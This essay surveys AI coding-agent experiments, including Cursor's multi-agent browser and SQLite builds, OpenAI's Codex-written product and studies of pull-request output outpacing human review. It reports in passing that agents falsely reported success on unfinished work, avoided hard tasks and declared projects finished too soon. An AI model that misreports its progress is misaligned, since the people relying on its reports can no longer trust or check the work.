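*Towards self-driving codebases* describes an attempt by Wilson Lin of Cursor to have agents build a web browser from scratch. Lin began by asking Claude Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan and then repeatedly telling it to keep going. The agent wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of what it was doing, got stuck on complicated details, and often stopped and reported success when it was far from finished.

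Lin next had the agent work out how the parts of the browser depended on each other, then manually started several agents on parts that could be worked on in parallel. The agents got more work done, but the results weren't much better, because the agents couldn't communicate with each other.

Lin found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and later GPT-5.2 followed instructions more precisely, and switched to them. The scaffold could then build a simple browser that didn't run JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. In an interview for Willison's *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), Lin said single agents were making better and better progress before the project moved to large groups of them. But a single agent would have taken far too long to build a complete browser.

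Getting a large group of agents to work together took several designs. At first, all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, which only one agent could change at a time. Agents failed to release the file, and 20 of them did about as much work as one to three would have. They also avoided the hard tasks.

Lin then gave the agents separate roles. A planner wrote the whole plan, an executor handed out tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another cycle. This solved many of the coordination problems, but everything had to wait for the slowest worker. When Lin merged the planner and executor into one agent, it had so many jobs that it sometimes stopped handing out work or declared the project finished too soon.

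In the final design, planners divide the project, create sub-planners for the larger parts and give workers narrow tasks. The planners write no code, much as in Anthropic's scaffold for building whole applications. Each worker has its own copy of the code and reports to its planner when it finishes.

This system ran for about a week without human help, with around 2,000 agents at its peak. The browser had more than a million lines of code. It could display pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, a little slowly and with JavaScript turned off. Lin later wrote in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that it "fell far short of polished software."

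### Separating the causes

Between the first attempt and the last, Cursor changed the model, how it organized the agents, the instructions, the amount of computing power and the structure of the browser's code. In a later run, Cursor split the code into many separate packages, so agents spent less time waiting for it to compile and got several times as much done.

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin wrote that the scaffold and models matter, "but the prompts matter more." Agents told to implement web standards went deep into obscure features that few pages use. Prompts that tell agents how to cooperate are part of the scaffold, but a prompt that describes what the browser should do is a specification, which any programmer would need.

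Single agents improved when the models did, before most of the redesign, which supports the view that model capability was the bottleneck. But the failed designs for large groups seem to have come after the switch to the better models, so those models alone didn't solve the coordination problem.

The experience supports the joint view less. Lin found GPT-5.2 a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, although OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1-Codex specifically for coding. Nobody had explicitly trained these models to work in Cursor's arrangement of planners and workers.

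A much smaller project suggests that a basic browser didn't require all this orchestration. Willison's *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026) reports that a programmer known as embedding-shapes built one in three days with a single Codex agent. The browser had 20,000 lines of code and could display formatted web pages. Willison had expected the job to need a sophisticated multi-agent scaffold. But the browser was simpler than Cursor's, and a skilled engineer directed the agent throughout, doing much of the work that Cursor's planners had to do.

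### The SQLite experiment

Cursor later ran a better-controlled test of its orchestration. It used its old and new multi-agent scaffolds to recreate SQLite, a widely used database program, from the 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the original code, its tests or the internet. Cursor ran both scaffolds with the same four combinations of models. It measured the share of database queries each program answered correctly, using a test suite the agents didn't know about.

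After four hours, programs from the new scaffold scored between 73% and 85%, and those from the old one between 11% and 77%. The new scaffold did better with every combination of models, and all its programs eventually scored 100%. With Grok 4.5, agents in the old scaffold ran into more than 70,000 conflicts between their edits in under two hours, and Cursor stopped the run. Agents in the new scaffold had fewer than 1,000 in four hours.

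Scaffolds with the same final score could also produce very different amounts of code. When Claude Fable 5 did the planning and a cheaper model did the rest, both the old and new scaffolds eventually passed every test, but the old one produced 64,305 lines of code for the database engine, compared with 9,908 for the new one.

This is good evidence that orchestration matters when many agents share a codebase. It doesn't show that many agents do better than one, because both scaffolds used many agents. Cursor chose a task that its old scaffold had struggled with, and Lin reports just one run of each setup. The company also has a commercial interest, because fleets of agents are now a core part of its product, according to The Decoder.

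Cursor had wanted to include a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but in the scaffold it went into runaway spirals, unlike the other models, and seemed more sensitive to the exact wording of the prompts. Cursor didn't have time to adapt the prompts. This looks like the kind of interaction between model and scaffold that the joint view predicts, although new prompts might have been enough to fix the problem.

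### A product with no handwritten code

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a five-month project in which an OpenAI team built an internal product without writing any code by hand. Codex wrote the product, its tests, its documentation and the team's tools. Three engineers, later seven, directed it through prompts. By February 2026, they had merged about 1,500 pull requests, the product had around a million lines of code, and hundreds of people at OpenAI had used it. Lopopolo estimates that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long, but nobody built a handwritten version for comparison.

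Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo blames on the environment rather than Codex's ability. When Codex failed, the engineers asked what it was missing and had it build the missing piece.

| Problem | What the team added |
|---|---|
| Codex couldn't see whether the product worked | A separate running copy for each change, which Codex could operate through a browser, along with its logs and performance data |
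| One long instruction file crowded out the task and went out of date | A guide of about 100 lines that pointed to more detailed documents, with automatic checks that these were current |
| The structure of the code could drift | Strict rules about which parts could depend on which, and error messages that told Codex how to fix violations |
| People couldn't review and test everything | Agents that reviewed changes and sent them back until they were satisfied |
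| Engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code | Background agents that looked for such code and proposed repairs |

Eventually, Codex could reproduce a reported bug, record a video of it, write a fix, test it in the running product and merge the change, all from one prompt. It asked for help only when it needed a person's judgment. Lopopolo writes that the hardest problems "now center on designing environments, feedback loops, and control systems."

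This extends the tooling view from the program around the model to the codebase itself. Much of what the team added, such as documentation and strict rules about structure, would also help human programmers. Some of it gave Codex information it had lacked. For example, an agent can't make a product start within 800 milliseconds if it can't measure the startup time.

The project doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the environment, because the models also changed. The team started in August 2025 with GPT-5, and OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.2 was more reliable at restructuring large codebases and completing fixes with less human help, which is much of what the team saw improve. Lopopolo also warns against assuming the results would carry over to projects without a similar investment.

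### Specifying and checking the work

As Codex wrote more code, the team's bottleneck became how much its engineers could test. Lin concluded from the SQLite experiment that the scarce resource was "the right description of intent." These remarks suggest that, at least for current projects, the limit is now how quickly people can decide what they want, check what they get and release it. This explanation competes with all three views.

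Work can go much faster when the specification and tests already exist. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from one programming language to another. Sumner, who created Bun, thought the job would take a small team a year. It took 11 days with an early version of Claude Fable 5 and about 50 automated workflows. The old code, more than 500,000 lines, specified what the new code should do, and an existing test suite with a million checks showed whether it did.

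Both the model and the orchestration seem to have mattered. Sumner made the attempt in order to test the new model, and at first didn't expect it to work. But when the agents started translating all the files at once, they interfered with each other's unsaved changes until Sumner banned the commands responsible. At least two other agents reviewed each piece of code, seeing only the change and not the reasoning behind it. Even with all this, Sumner spent much of the 11 days reading output and correcting the workflows. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.)

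### Twice as many pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The typical pull request also got larger, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into more pieces.

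To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to coworkers whose use didn't change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer adopted AI and grew with further use, reaching about 46% above its earlier level by April 2026. The rest of the doubling came from changes that affected all developers, and this comparison can't show whether AI caused them. The 46% estimate is also uncertain, because developers chose how much to use AI, and the more productive ones may have used it more.

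Human review didn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews made up the difference, rising from about 19% to 84% of pull requests.

The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but many bugs never lead to a revert, and code that is merely hard to maintain doesn't either. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

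Evidence from open-source AI projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few very active people may account for it.

### From writing code to releasing it

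*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using public activity and Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. It matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because someone from the same period might have been using AI without leaving a public trace. The table shows how much output rose 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

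| Output | Code completion | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured |

Adding up each row gives the study's main result, that commits rose by about 180% and releases by only 30%. This slightly exaggerates the gap, because the commit figure includes autonomous agents and the release figure doesn't. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still more than four times the increase in releases.

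Developers might also adopt a new tool just when they are about to be busy. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool that doesn't use AI. These developers' commits rose by 23% in the long run, far less than the rise among those who adopted interactive agents. But the study covers only public projects, so it leaves out most software that companies write for their own use.

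Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A*, and people put the same effort as before into the next. The output of the next stage then grows by a factor of:

*G* = [*θA*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + (1 − *θ*)]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

Here *θ* measures how much the next stage depends on the output of the one before, and *ρ* measures how easily that output can replace human effort. Values of about *θ* = 0.75 and *ρ* = −3 best fit the data on code completion, and this *ρ* means that the output can't easily replace human effort. With these values, tripling the output of one stage raises the output of the next by 53%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 59%.

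The calculation shows how a human bottleneck could produce the pattern, but not that it did. Demirer and colleagues chose two parameters to fit five data points and describe the model as highly stylized. Some of the extra code may also have been worth less. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, yet the total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase. The apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them.

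### Why people are short of time

A shortage of reviewers can be partly a problem with models or tools. If a model makes fewer mistakes, people need less time to check its work, and better automatic tests can replace some human review. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* bases the case for testing on its author's years at Centaur, a chip designer that didn't review code by default. Centaur had about 1,000 machines generating and running tests, and shipped less than one significant bug a year.

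The author thinks a similar approach could let people ship AI-written code without reading it. But current models are bad at deciding what to test, and the author hasn't found a way to keep such a system improving without feedback from people or from software in use.

The two productivity studies disagree about whether newer models helped. A study by He and colleagues found that AI users didn't gain more than non-users after the release of Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. Demirer and colleagues studied people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, and found that its effect on their commits rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out, around the time many programmers noticed a big improvement.

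The test by He and colleagues is the weaker of the two. It would miss any benefit that reached the whole company, and only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release. Demirer and colleagues also found no such rise among early users of code completion while its model stayed the same, which makes it less likely that the rise came simply from practice. However, Anthropic was updating Claude Code as well as its models, so the scaffold could have contributed.

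### When one limit replaces another

The limits set by people today can't show what held agents back in 2023. Suppose a hypothetical team's agents can write two usable changes a day and its people can review ten. The team releases two changes a day, and hiring more reviewers wouldn't increase that number. If the agents improve until they can write 50, the team releases ten, and reviewers become the bottleneck. The shortage of reviewers shows that the agents got much better, but not whether models or scaffolds were responsible.

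The same problem affects OpenAI's claim that environments have become the hard part. Documentation and background cleanup matter a lot when an agent can write most of a product, but they would have made little difference to an agent that usually failed to fix a single bug. A team could therefore be right that its environment is the best thing to improve in 2026, even if the model was the main obstacle three years earlier.

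Cursor's experience gives a better clue about the order in which these limits appeared. Lin moved on to large groups of agents only after single agents had started to make good progress. Dividing up a project can't help much until agents can complete the pieces. AutoGPT and BabyAGI also divided goals into lists of tasks, but in 2023 their agents often couldn't finish them, partly because the scaffolds were crude.
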